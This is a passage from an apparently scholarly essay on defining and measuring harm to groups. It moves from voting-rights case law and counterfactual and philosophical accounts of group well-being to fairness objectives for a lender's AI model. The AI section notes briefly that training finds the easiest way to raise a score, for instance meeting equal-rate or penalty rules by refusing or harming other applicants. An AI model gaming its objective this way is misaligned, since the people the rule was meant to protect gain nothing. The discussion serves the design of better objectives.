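The first condition establishes that a better map exists, and the other two that it would change who wins. Later cases added that the proposed district must be "reasonably configured", which limits which alternative maps count as available. Challengers who met all three conditions still had to show, from the "totality of the circumstances", that the political process was not equally open to the minority. Gingles therefore combined a central test of policy effects with this broader requirement.

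Section 5 of the same Act used another baseline, which was minority voters' position before a change. It required some states and localities to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The school board of Bossier Parish, Louisiana, adopted a new district map in 1992. Walsh (2000) reported in *Law & Courts* that Black people made up 20% of the parish, but no Black candidate had ever won a seat on the 12-member board. The Justice Department told the board to create two majority-Black districts, but the board refused. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for the board by five votes to four. It held that under Section 5 the government could withhold approval only if a change left minority voters worse off than before, even if the board had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Because no Black candidate had won a seat under the old map, the new one could hardly leave Black voters with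 fewer seats.

In the *Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board Brief of Appellee on Reargument*, the board's lawyers had argued that a challenge to an existing system compares it with an available alternative, while Section 5 compares a proposed change with the system before it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) also noted that the 1992 map would become the baseline for judging the board's next one. Such a baseline can therefore carry an old disadvantage from one map to the next. In 2006, Congress overrode the part of the ruling about discriminatory purpose. Section 5 has had almost no effect since 2013, when the Court struck down the formula that decided which places it covered.

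### What Callais changed

The Gingles test lasted longer. In June 2023 the Court applied it in *Allen v. Milligan* and found that challengers to Alabama's congressional map were likely to succeed. On 29 April 2026 the Court rewrote the test in *Louisiana v. Callais*.

Louisiana had drawn six congressional districts, one of them with a majority of minority voters. After voters and civil rights groups sued under Section 2, the legislature created a second such district. Other voters, who described themselves as non-Black, then sued, arguing that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. The Supreme Court agreed. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that a map violates Section 2 only if the evidence strongly suggests that the state intentionally gave minority voters "less opportunity because of their race".

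According to the Congressional Research Service, this affects each part of the test. Challengers must now produce an alternative map, drawn without using race as a criterion, that achieves all of the state's legitimate aims, which can include protecting incumbents and helping the governing party. They must also show racial bloc voting that party affiliation can't explain. The evidence about circumstances must focus on intentional discrimination today, not in the past.

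The new conditions make a better map much harder to find. If the governing party in the five-district state wants all five seats, and the minority votes for the other party, then no map can give the minority two seats and also meet the state's aim. The minority loses as much as before, but no alternative map is better in the sense the Court now requires.

The condition about party resembles the lender's choice of what to hold fixed. If every minority voter supports one party and everyone else supports the other, an analysis that controls for party can't find a separate effect of race, because neither party has both minority and other voters to compare. This is the lack of overlap that Tolbert described. The Court required the challengers to separate race from politics, and they lose if either could explain the map, so their chance of winning falls as party follows race more closely.

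Comparisons between maps still matter. The majority reasoned that if a state's own computer program kept producing maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejected them without a valid reason, that would support a strong inference of intent. Under Gingles, a better map helped to show what the minority had lost, but now it is mainly evidence of why the state chose its map. In the terms used here, the Court has moved Section 2 from harm to a group towards harm because of membership.

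Justice Thomas, in a concurrence that Justice Gorsuch joined, criticised earlier cases for giving racial groups, in effect, a right to roughly proportional representation. In the five-district example, two seats for 40% of the voters is exactly proportional, so a test for the best available map might turn into a standard of justice. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, replied in dissent that the majority had made Section 2 "a nullity". She argued that a state accused of diluting minority votes now only has to say it was seeking partisan advantage.

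Within weeks of the ruling, some legislatures were considering or had passed maps that eliminated majority-minority districts. Black voters in Mississippi had won a case that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under new maps, but Callais undid that victory (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). Rakove (2026), in *The Roberts Court's Gutting of the Voting Rights Act Nears Completion*, argues that Callais and *Allen v. Milligan* have exposed a basic misinterpretation of the Act. After the November midterms, Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, reported an election law scholar's view that the results may have softened the ruling's immediate political impact but not its long-term consequences for minority representation.

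### What would each group have needed?

Policy effects are the changes in outcomes that result from changing a policy while group membership stays the same. Backtracking counterfactuals keep both the policy and membership fixed, and describe what else would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

Whereas an intervention replaces one of a model's equations, a backtracking counterfactual leaves them all alone and changes the background conditions. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, illustrate the difference with three equations, to which it helps to attach labels:

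- education = background
- income = education + luck
- savings = education + income + other causes

A woman has education 1, income 2 and savings 2, so her luck must be 1 and the other causes of her savings −1. An intervention that sets her income to 3 overwrites the income equation, so her education stays at 1 and her savings are 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. To get the same income by backtracking, something earlier has to change. If her luck had been 2, her savings would again be 3. If her education had been 2, they would be 4. If her education and luck had both been 1.5, they would be 3.5.

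The backtracking question therefore has no single answer until someone specifies which background changes are more likely, or closer to what actually happened. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking and interventional counterfactuals suit different tasks, and they don't present backtracking as a replacement for interventions.

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) apply backtracking to discrimination. They vary only the background conditions that a person could change, and her race stays as it is. The method changes no equations, so it doesn't need modularity, the assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mainly criticize.

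The running example is an employer who makes an offer to anyone who belongs to the majority or whose qualifications exceed a threshold. If qualification scores in both groups follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 0, every majority applicant gets an offer but only half of the minority applicants do.

Bynum and colleagues define a group's opportunity as the distribution of changeable traits with which its members could get the outcome. A majority applicant could get an offer with any score, so the average score for majority applicants with offers is 0. A minority applicant needs a positive score, so the average for minority applicants with offers is about 0.8. Effort is the distance between the traits people have and those they would need to get the outcome. Rejected minority applicants have an average score of about −0.8, which is about 1.6 standard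 deviations below the average for minority applicants with offers. The employer never rejects majority applicants, so there is no such distance to measure for them.

This describes the unfairness well in terms a rejected applicant could use. The description is less clear when the groups start out with different traits. Bynum and colleagues simulated hiring with two age groups. When qualifications were equally common in both, a model that used neither age nor age-related circumstances gave everyone equal opportunity. But when circumstances linked to age had affected one of the qualifications, no model did, including a random one.

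The lender example shows why. If the lender gave out loans by lottery, 80% of A's winners would have long records and only 40% of B's would. The distributions differ, so the lottery fails the standard, even though everyone has the same chance of a loan. Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness would require changing whatever made the records unequal. Someone who considers that inequality acceptable can instead leave record length out of the set of traits that represents opportunity, and the lottery no longer fails. Bynum and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the choice of traits in data on American law students. With entrance exam scores in the set, none of their four predictors met the standard, including one built to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Choosing which traits to include is a moral decision, like Jackson's choice of allowable differences.

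Nor does equal effort track loss. A simple measure of effort at the lender is the difference between the share of long records among a group's approved applicants and the share among those it refuses:

| | Long records among the refused | Long records among the approved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, old rule | 70.6% | 84.8% | 14.3 |
| B, old rule | 28.6% | 48.3% | 19.7 |
| A, new model | 36.4% | 92.3% | 55.9 |
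| B, new model | 8.7% | 66.7% | 58.0 |

The switch makes approval depend more on record length for everyone, but it narrows the difference between the two groups from more than 5 points to about 2. An auditor who looked only at equality of effort would conclude that the new model is fairer to B, even though B's applicants get 40 fewer loans. Backtracking is better at describing the obstacles a group faces than at measuring how much a policy harms it.

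### The same loss for different reasons

None of these methods shows that people were harmed because of their group membership. Suppose two cities cancel identical bus lines, and in each city most of the riders belong to the same religious minority. One council does it to save money, and the other does it to make the minority move away. The policy's effect on the minority is the same in both cities, but only the second council harmed people because of their religion.

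Backtracking has the same limit. A second employer might make an offer to anyone who is qualified or went to a certain school. If every majority applicant went there and no minority applicant did, and qualifications are the only trait that counts as opportunity, the results are identical to those for the employer who favours the majority outright. The second employer may have chosen the school to exclude the minority, or he may have gone there himself and never thought about it. To find out, we would have to look at his reasons or at how he treats an unusual applicant, such as someone from the minority who did attend the school.

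For some purposes this doesn't matter. A city deciding whether to restore a bus line can act on the riders' loss whatever the reason for it, and a regulator might want to limit such losses when a lender changes its model. But the policy effect also doesn't explain why B deserves special attention. Applicants with short records lost 160 approvals because of the lender's switch, four times B's net loss, and someone could calculate a policy effect for left-handed applicants too. If B's loss matters more, the reason must lie outside the formula, such as banks' refusal, for generations, to lend to B's members.

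## Who or what is harmed when a group is harmed?

Group B received 40 fewer loans when the lender switched to its new model. We can describe this loss by its effect on individual applicants. At least 120 of them, all with short records, lost a loan they would have had under the old rule, and at least 80 with long records gained one. We can also treat B as a statistical whole, whose approval rate fell by 4 percentage points. Or perhaps B has a good of its own, apart from how its members are doing, just as a football club can have a terrible year while all its players get richer.

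### A lost language and a fall in income

Suppose a minority has 1,000 members, who all speak its language. The government closes the minority's schools, parents start raising their children in the majority language, and sixty years later nobody speaks the old one. Some members clearly lose something, such as a grandmother who can't talk to her grandchildren in the language she knows best. But it is hard to say what her grandson loses if he has a better job than he would otherwise have had and no wish to learn the language.

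Statistics don't settle whether the group was harmed, because the answer depends on which statistic we choose. Average income may have risen. The share of members who speak the language has fallen from 100% to zero, but we need some further reason to call that a loss. Many people would say that the minority itself lost something, and cases like this make it seem plausible that a group has a good of its own.

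Income is different. If a group's average income drops from $30,000 to $29,000, the statistical whole is worse off by definition. Every member may have lost $1,000, one in ten may have lost $10,000, or nobody may have lost anything. For example, if a group of 100 people who earn $30,000 each is joined by ten immigrants who earned $15,000 abroad and now earn $19,000, the average falls to $29,000, although nobody is worse off and ten people are better off. Losing income may not harm the group's own good either, since a religious order whose members take a vow of poverty might lose most of its income and flourish.

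### Can a group have a good of its own?

Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, distinguishes four views of how a group's well-being relates to that of its members:

- On the eliminative view, groups have no well-being. This seems right for a crowd waiting for a shop to open.
- On the reductive view, a group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being and nothing else.
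- On the partial view, it also depends on something further, such as whether the group achieves its mission.
- On the independent view, it doesn't depend on the members' well-being at all, which may be true of a company.

The reductive view needs a function that turns the members' welfare into the group's welfare, and the philosopher Ben Bradley pointed out problems with the obvious ones. A sum ranks an enormous group of people whose lives are barely good above a smaller group who are all thriving. An average can be dominated by one person. In a version of Bradley's example with numbers added, one group has 100 people who all have welfare 5, and another has 99 people with 3 and a man called George with 303. The second group has a higher average, 6, though 99 of its members are worse off than anyone in the first. Bradley still prefers the average to the other functions he considers. Wiland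 thinks we should look beyond such functions before settling on one, and suspects that different views are true of different groups.

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, defends the view that organised groups (those with some way of making decisions, such as firms and states) have well-being. If a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason, all its employees and shareholders are better off, but the company loses assets, and we would naturally say that this is bad for it. If so, its well-being isn't simply the sum of theirs.

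The main objection is that companies aren't conscious, and that only conscious beings can have well-being. Takahashi accepts the first part for the sake of argument but rejects the second, because many theories of well-being don't require consciousness. If well-being is getting what one wants, a charity that aims to reduce poverty can do well or badly, provided that its aims are enough like desires. Achievement may also be part of well-being, and groups can certainly achieve things. Takahashi suggests instead that something has well-being only if it can be conscious or has a part that has well-being, a weaker requirement that still rules out chairs and stones.

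The crowd outside the shop meets the requirement, however, because it has people in it. This doesn't contradict Takahashi, who offers the requirement only as a necessary condition, but it means that the positive case rests on groups having aims. A church, a trade union or a tribe with a council can have aims. Neither women nor people born in 1990 have a procedure for deciding anything as a group. Takahashi takes no position on such groups, which are the ones discrimination law mostly protects. The minority that lost its language is a better candidate for group harm if it had a council that tried to save the language than if it was a set of scattered families.

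Takahashi also argues that even if only pleasure and pain mattered to well-being, groups could have a well-being level of zero rather than no level at all. But a group whose level was always zero still couldn't be harmed, because it could never be worse off than it would otherwise have been.

If some groups have a good of their own, setbacks to it might also harm their members directly. Wiland imagines two cross-country runners on opposing teams who both hope the same team will win. They finish in the same time, too slow to affect either team's score. He finds it plausible that when that team wins, the runner who belongs to it benefits in a way the other doesn't. This raises a worry about double counting, since the member's gain might then benefit the team, which would benefit the member again. Wiland shows that the total needn't grow without limit. In his example, a professor's discovery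 raises her well-being from 50 to 60, and the further benefit through her department leaves her below 61. But anyone who adds harm to a group to harm to its members still has to check that they aren't counting the same loss twice.

### Workers who used to be owners

An individualist can keep most of our ordinary talk about groups while denying that it refers to anything beyond individual people. Wiland quotes the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who holds that a group's welfare is either a metaphor or the collective welfare of its members. On this view, the loss of the language was bad only for the people who would have valued speaking it.

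Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, agrees that only individuals matter in the end, but argues that we can still evaluate policies by what they do to groups. For example, labour inspectors visit a firm owned by Xavier, Yan and Zoe, conclude that workers have too little power, and propose a law to give them more. Before the law takes effect, Xavier and Yan lose their positions and become factory workers at another company. The law therefore helps them, and years later it helps Zoe's daughter, who wasn't born when the inspectors came. If the inspectors had been concerned only for the individuals who were workers at the time of their visit, helping Xavier and Yan would look like a mistake, which it obviously isn't.

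The individualist can reply that the inspectors were concerned about whichever individuals would be workers when the law applied. Lyon answers that this is the same as concern for the group, and admits that the two descriptions now differ mostly in wording. That seems right. The example shows that a policy can aim to help people nobody can list yet, but it doesn't show that workers as a group have a good of their own.

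Lyon also explains why a loss to group B might matter more than a loss to left-handed applicants. If people with surnames from N to Z were much poorer than everyone else in their country purely by coincidence, their poverty would be bad, but a campaign for justice for N-to-Z surnames would make no sense. Lyon thinks a group is relevant to social justice if membership helps to explain its members' disadvantage and people could change this. B meets the test if banks refused its members for generations. This test brings back a causal claim about membership, but the claim is about how institutions treated a group and doesn't require imagining one applicant with a different ancestry.

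### How much does each member lose?

Even an individualist has to decide how large each person's loss is. In *Oppression, Harm, and Feminist Philosophy* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Clair Baleshta argues that the size of the loss depends on the person's position in society. She imagines two people who go blind. One has assistive technology and accessible public services, and lives where disability carries no stigma, so going blind may not harm him at all. The other has none of these advantages and probably suffers serious harm. Philosophers who use blindness as a standard example of harm overlook this difference. Baleshta defines harm as an adverse impact on well-being, much as Johansson and Risberg do, but she takes well-being to consist partly of a person's relations with other people and with institutions.

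The counterfactual comparative account can handle the example of the two blind people, because it compares how each of them fares with how he would otherwise have fared in his own society. The example is a bigger problem for anyone who measures harm by counting losses of one kind. Such a count treats all of the lender's refusals as equal. But if rejected applicants from group A can borrow from relatives, and those from group B can't because banks kept their families poor, then 40 lost loans do more harm in B than they would in A.

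Baleshta also thinks that harm to one member can harm others by making them more vulnerable. Wiland doubts a similar claim by the philosopher Larry May, who holds that an attack on some members harms all of them if the others could as easily have been attacked. If someone murders a tourist for being American, Wiland says, other American travellers could have been the victim, but it sounds strange to say that they were harmed. The two positions are compatible, because even if a traveller loses nothing merely because she could have been the victim, she does lose something if the murder makes another attack more likely or leaves her too frightened to travel.

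### When the poorest members leave

The effect of the lender's policy was easy to calculate partly because the same people belonged to B before and after the switch, but some policies change who belongs to a group. Suppose a tribe has 100 members, 80 with welfare 10 and 20 with welfare 5, so the mean is 9. Its council introduces a levy that the poorest members can't pay and expels them for not paying, which lowers their welfare to 4.

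| Whose welfare we average | Without the levy | With the levy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever is a member | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| The original 100 | 9 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| The 80 who stay | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The 20 who leave | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The levy hurts 20 people and helps nobody, but the average member is now better off. The policy effect formula has to specify whose outcomes it averages. Let G(p) be the group a person would belong to under the levy, p, and G(q) the group she would belong to without it, q. Then:

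- effect with fixed reference = E[Y(p) | G(q) = g] − E[Y(q) | G(q) = g] = 8.8 − 9 = −0.2
- effect with shifting reference = E[Y(p) | G(p) = g] − E[Y(q) | G(q) = g] = 10 − 9 = +1

"The tribe" can refer to the same 100 people under every policy (fixed reference) or to whoever belongs under each policy (shifting reference). Haslanger's definition of "woman" caused a similar problem earlier, because women stopped counting as women once a law freed them from subordination.

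In *Voices From Another World* (2007), the philosopher Caspar Hare says that sometimes what matters is what would have happened to whoever would have been in your position, rather than what would have happened to you. Lyon illustrates the idea with a breakthrough in cancer drugs in 2019. By 2039 its indirect effects have changed many lives, and a man called Smith has cancer that he would not otherwise have got. The breakthrough was bad for Smith, but cancer patients in 2039, whoever they are, fare better than cancer patients would have fared without it. Philosophers say that the breakthrough made things worse *de re* (for the particular person) and better *de dicto* (for whoever fits the description).

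We would overlook the drug's benefit if we used fixed reference, and the levy's harm if we used shifting reference. A partial remedy is to average over everyone who would belong to the group under either policy. For the tribe, we would count the original 100 people, so the levy does harm. For the group that ten immigrants joined, we would count 110 people, whose average income rises from about $28,600 to $29,000. Both results seem right, but this method only works if everyone we count would be alive under both policies.

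### Members who would not have existed

Large policies also affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out an argument that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. If, as Appiah granted, a different egg and sperm make a different child, then a couple who conceive a month later will almost certainly have a different child. Almost any large-scale change to people's lives also affects when and with whom they have children. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

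In one of Derek Parfit's cases, a community uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, and much worse after that. But the people who live in the bad period would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice hasn't made any of them worse off. The choice still seems wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the view that what is bad must be bad for someone.

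The same can happen to a group. Suppose a government lets a mine poison the river that a fishing community depends on. A century later, the community has 1,000 members with welfare 6. If the government had protected the river, there would have been 1,000 different members with welfare 9. No individual member is worse off than she would have been. With shifting reference, the community is worse off by 3 points on average. If the community has a good of its own, that good may have suffered too, because the same community would have existed either way.

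Atkins (2024) makes this argument about species in *Species' Wellbeing, Counterfactual Comparative Harm, and the Non-Identity Problem*. Climate change may affect which polar bears mate, so a bear called Knut might owe his existence to it, in which case climate change can't have left him worse off. But polar bears existed long before climate change, so the species can be worse off than it would have been. Atkins measures a species' well-being by adding the welfare of its present members to the welfare we can expect in the near future. When wolves kill a sick caribou, that can be bad for the caribou and good for its species. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025) defends the view that a species' well-being consists in what benefits its animals considered as parts of the species, a position between the good of the whole and the animals' total welfare.

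Two problems with Atkins's view are more serious for human groups than for species. Atkins accepts that the polar bear species might be better off if Knut had never existed and healthier bears had lived instead. Applied to people, this measure would count replacing a group's members with happier ones as just as good for the group as making the existing members happier. Atkins also concedes that a species that evolved because of climate change couldn't be worse off because of it. Some human groups likewise exist because of an injustice. The slave trade brought together people from many parts of Africa, and without it their descendants in America would not exist as a group. We therefore can't say that the trade left that group worse off than it would otherwise have been, although we can say that it harmed the people it enslaved.

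Berndt Rasmussen explains what is wrong with discrimination by comparing how a person fares with how she would have fared otherwise, and this comparison is especially difficult for birth cohorts. Suppose that in 2028 a parliament halves the future state pension of everyone born after 2030, and many couples change their plans for having children. Nora is born in 2031 and would not have existed without the law, so we can't ask how she would have fared if parliament had rejected it. We also can't ask how she would have fared if she had been born in 2029, since that child would have been somebody else. But if the pension office had mistakenly recorded her birth year as 2029, she would have got a full pension. So Nora can't complain that the 2028 vote left her worse off, but she can complain about how the office treats her when she retires, and about any later parliament that could have repealed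 the law and didn't.

The fishing community is in the same position. Its members can object if the government now refuses to clean the river, but none of them can say that she would have been better off if the government had never allowed the mine. If we say the mine harmed the community, we have to accept that a group can be harmed even when no member can make that complaint. Parfit thought this was a weakness in appeals to whoever fits a description, because no familiar moral principle lets us infer that an act is wrong from the fact that it is worse for whoever is there. The community's council could complain on its behalf if the community has a good of its own, but not if the harm is only a worse average among its members.

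Some philosophers try to base an individual's complaint on rights instead of loss. A ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race violates his rights, even if the plane later crashes and kills everyone on board. Perhaps each member of the fishing community likewise has a right to clean water, although she would not have existed without the mine. Parfit doubted that violating such a right makes a choice wrong if the person doesn't regret the choice, because we could treat her as having waived the right. The philosopher David Velleman replies that being glad to have been born doesn't waive the right. If he is right, members of the community can complain that the government's original decision violated their rights, but not that it left them worse off.

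## Which definitions can serve as an objective for an AI system?

Suppose the lender wants to retrain its AI model so that it no longer harms group B. The developers need an objective, which is a quantity that training raises, lowers or keeps within a limit. A good definition of harm can still make a bad objective. The developers must be able to estimate the quantity, and the model's decisions must affect it. It also shouldn't improve when the model does something that helps nobody, because training tends to find the easiest way to improve a score, even if nobody intended it.

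There are five main candidates:

- The model makes the same decision when an auditor swaps the cues to an applicant's group.
- The effect of membership along unfair paths stays below a limit.
- Both groups have equal outcomes.
- No group loses more than a set amount from a change of policy.
- No decision acts on what makes up the group in a way that a moral theory condemns.

### Meeting a rule without helping anyone

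The swap test is easy to run, and the model's outputs determine the result. But the lender's model already passes, so training it to pass would change nothing.

Equal approval rates are just as easy to measure, but the model could get a perfect score by refusing more of A's applicants. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports cases in which fairness constraints left some subgroups significantly worse off. Equal rates also conflict with the swap test here. If the model can use record length but not group membership, the two groups have equal approval rates only when record length makes no difference. With the same number of loans, every applicant would then have a 66% chance of approval.

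Limiting path-specific effects is harder, because estimating them requires a causal graph that the developers may not have. The model also can't undo banks' past refusals, only change how much weight it gives to credit records. Suppose the developers cap the effect that runs through records at 8 points, its size under the old rule. Long records are 40 points more common in A, so a long record can raise an applicant's chance of approval by at most 20 points. The model could comply by approving 50% of applicants with long records and 30% of those with short ones. B would then get 380 loans, 160 fewer than now.

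A limit on policy harm works better as an objective because the developers can easily estimate the loss, and refusing more of A's applicants doesn't help the model comply. Suppose B must get at least the 580 approvals it had before. If the model still approves 90% of long records, it must approve a share s of short ones, where 360 + 600s = 580, so s is about 37% instead of 30%. Applying the same rates to A leaves a gap of about 21 points.

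However, the model could also reach 580 by approving every applicant with a long record while still approving only 30% of those with short ones. B would be no worse off as a group, but the gap would grow to 28 points, and at least 120 of B's applicants with short records would still lose a loan. The developers could prevent this by setting a separate limit for B's members with short records or by requiring the model to approve everyone the old rule approved.

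| Rule, and one way to meet it | A's approvals | B's approvals | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test: keep the new model | 780 | 540 | 24 |
| Equal rates: refuse more of A | 540 | 540 | 0 |
| Path effect of 8 points: approve fewer long records | 460 | 380 | 8 |
| B no worse off: approve 37% of short records | 793 | 580 | 21 |
| B no worse off: approve every long record | 860 | 580 | 28 |
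| No applicant worse off: keep every old approval | 820 | 660 | 16 |

Of these options, keeping every old approval is best for B after the fact, but the lender would make 160 more loans than under the new model, all to people with short records. A lender that switched models to avoid defaults may not be able to afford those extra loans.

### When fairness requires a lottery

Causal fairness criteria have another drawback, which *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* demonstrates with a simulated college. The college has 100,000 applicants and can admit a fixed share of them. Applicants from one racial group have had fewer educational opportunities, so on average they are less prepared and have lower test scores. The admissions officers see only race and test scores. They all want more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, though some care more about diversity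 than others.

The paper calculates the best policy under each of several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness and a limit on one unfair path. In every case, some other policy would admit more students from the disadvantaged group and produce more graduates. Every admissions officer would prefer that alternative, so economists call the fair policy Pareto-dominated.

Under counterfactual fairness, the college has to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. The applicant with the best chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average of the chances she would have had as a member of the other group, over all the scores she might have got. If she might have got any score, the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has the same top chance. Everyone in her own group must also match the other group's average, so they have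 the top chance too.

This argument has exceptions. If membership in the other group would shift everyone's score by exactly the same number of points, the college could set two cut-offs that many points apart. If the officers also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, they could select by age but still not by score. The broader result, that fair policies are dominated, holds for almost every distribution of applicants, assuming that the officers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and that no large block of applicants is equally valuable to them. One criterion, which requires that rejected applicants from each group would have graduated at the same rate if admitted, can avoid this result in principle, but not in the college example.

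"Dominated" refers to what the officers want, not to how the applicants fare. Suppose the lender makes 1,320 loans by lottery, and 90% of borrowers with long records repay, compared with 70% of those with short ones. Each group gets 660 loans, and borrowers repay about 1,082 of the 1,320. The lender could instead approve 700 applicants from B, including all 400 with long records, and 620 from A, all with long records. Borrowers would then repay 1,128 loans. Anyone who cares about repayment and about lending to B would prefer this policy, but A would get 40 fewer loans. With a fixed number of loans, no policy can give more to both groups.

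Someone who thinks people have a right to decisions that race doesn't influence could accept all of this and still prefer the lottery. The best policies in the college example also use a different cut-off for each race, which American colleges have not been allowed to do since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling. But the result is a serious objection to using these criteria as an objective for reducing harm, because meeting them can leave the disadvantaged group with fewer places.

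*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) returns to the same example with a criterion closer to a limit on policy harm. The criterion compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. It allows many of the policies that the officers would consider best, partly because its baseline is lenient, like a baseline of no lending at all for the lender.

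### Penalising harm

The methods so far count outcomes, so a loss to one person cancels out an equal gain to another. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes an objective that gives losses extra weight. It imagines a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first of two treatments cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only the second kills patients who would have recovered without it. These make up 10% of the patients who receive it.

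Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the person's utility, then:

- harm: h(a, x, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))
- harm-averse objective: V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λh(a, x, y)

The first line averages the person's losses over the outcomes y* that she might have had under the default, given what actually happened to her. The max(0, …) stops gains from cancelling losses. In the second line, λ is the degree of harm aversion. If λ is 0, the system maximises utility, and if λ is 1, it accepts one unit of harm only for at least two units of benefit.

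Richens and colleagues applied this to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model of how patients' symptoms respond to different doses. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without harm aversion and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the top of the range, a slightly better average response came with much more harm, so they could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect.

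They also prove that no objective based only on actions and outcomes can replace the penalty in all circumstances. For example, a developer could give a lower score to deaths under the riskier treatment, and this might work in the hospital where she trained the system. But under fairly weak conditions, the relation between treatments and outcomes could change in a way that makes the same objective lead to needless harm, even after retraining.

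We can sum the objective over a group by counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and treating the old rule as the default. The switch then changes the total for group B by −40 − λH, where H is the number of B's applicants who lost an approval. This is negative for any λ of zero or more, so a system that maximized only B's total would keep the old rule. Across both groups, the switch adds a net 80 approvals, but at least 160 applicants lose one. The total therefore rises only if λ is below 80 ÷ 160 = 0.5, and the threshold is lower if more than 160 applicants lose an approval.

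The choice of default matters here as much as the choice of baseline did for policy effects. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats no patients counts as harming nobody. Richens and colleagues allow other defaults, such as standard medical practice, but someone still has to choose one.

### How many of B's applicants lost a loan?

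The harm-averse objective requires H, which approval rates alone don't determine. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, explains why even a randomised experiment usually can't show how many people a change has hurt. Suppose 50% of a website's users click a button under the old design, and 50% under the new one. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

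Kallus derives the narrowest range that the data allow. If n_x is the number of people with traits x, and old_x and new_x are their approval rates, then:

- fewest people harmed = Σ_x n_x × max(0, old_x − new_x)
- most people harmed = Σ_x n_x × min(old_x, 1 − new_x)

For B's 600 applicants with short records, the approval rate fell from 50% to 30%, so at least 120 and at most all 300 of those the old rule approved lost their approval. For the 400 with long records, the rate rose from 70% to 90%. The new model rejects 40 of them, and the old rule might have approved anywhere from none to all of those 40. In total, between 120 and 340 of B's applicants lost their approval, depending on how much the old and new decisions overlap.

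Knowing more about the applicants narrows the range. Without data on record length, we would know only that B's approval rate fell from 58% to 54%, and the range would be 40 to 460. Even the narrower range matters for the objective, because if as many applicants as possible lost approvals, the total across both groups would be 520, and the switch would pass only if λ were below about 0.15.

A lender that still has its old rule can avoid the problem by running the old and new rules on every file and counting the files on which they differ. It can't do this if human loan officers made the old decisions. In either case, it can't observe how a loan would have affected a refused applicant, such as whether they would have built a business or gone bankrupt.

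An extra assumption can sometimes reduce the range to a single number. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that makes an expert choose her answer from a shortlist. The software causes harm when she would have been right on her own but is wrong with the shortlist. The paper assumes that removing wrong answers from a list never turns a correct choice into a mistake. If so, harm occurs exactly when the expert would have been right on her own and the shortlist leaves out the right answer. Developers can estimate how often this happens from experts' unaided answers, before anyone uses the software.

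No experiment can confirm that assumption, because it concerns how the same expert would answer the same question under two different shortlists. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also give a range for the harm based on a weaker assumption about experts' success rates, which researchers can test. Developers can then set a limit on harm and look for shortlists that stay within it. Using data from two studies with human participants, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between limiting harm and improving the experts' average accuracy.

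The corresponding assumption for the lender is that both rules rank applicants with the same record length in the same order and differ only in their approval cutoffs. Then nobody with a long record lost an approval, nobody with a short record gained one, and exactly 120 of B's applicants were harmed. This assumption is not very plausible if the lender bought an AI model because it uses information the old rule ignored.

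### From harmed people to a harmed group

Adding up individual harms treats 120 losses in B the same as 120 losses spread evenly over the population. Beckers and colleagues think people would object more to a policy that harmed 1,000 poor African-Americans than to one that harmed 1,000 people picked at random. They propose listing in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. If the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a margin β, the policy gets a fixed penalty α. The list could also include groups not defined by race or sex, such as the residents of a neighbourhood in the path of a new motorway.

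The penalty can reward the lender for harming A instead of reducing the harm to B. If as few applicants as possible lose approvals, the switch harms 12% of B and 8% of all applicants, a difference of 4 points. With a margin of 3 points, the lender incurs the penalty. It could avoid the penalty by withdrawing approval from 20 more of A's applicants, which would raise the overall figure to 9%. If α is greater than 20, the model would get a better score for doing this. A limit on B's own losses doesn't have this problem, because harming A doesn't help meet it.

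### Training for the group that does worst

Another way to protect groups is to train a system for whichever group does worst under it. In the notation for policy effects, the system chooses the policy p that maximises

min_g E[Y(p) | G = g],

the lowest average outcome of any group. For the lender, this rule ranks the model that counts rent payments first, the old policy second and the new model last, which is the order of B's approval rates. Unlike a limit on policy harm, the rule needs no baseline, only a list of available policies. It gives the lender no reason to refuse A's applicants, but it doesn't count A's losses either until A falls below B.

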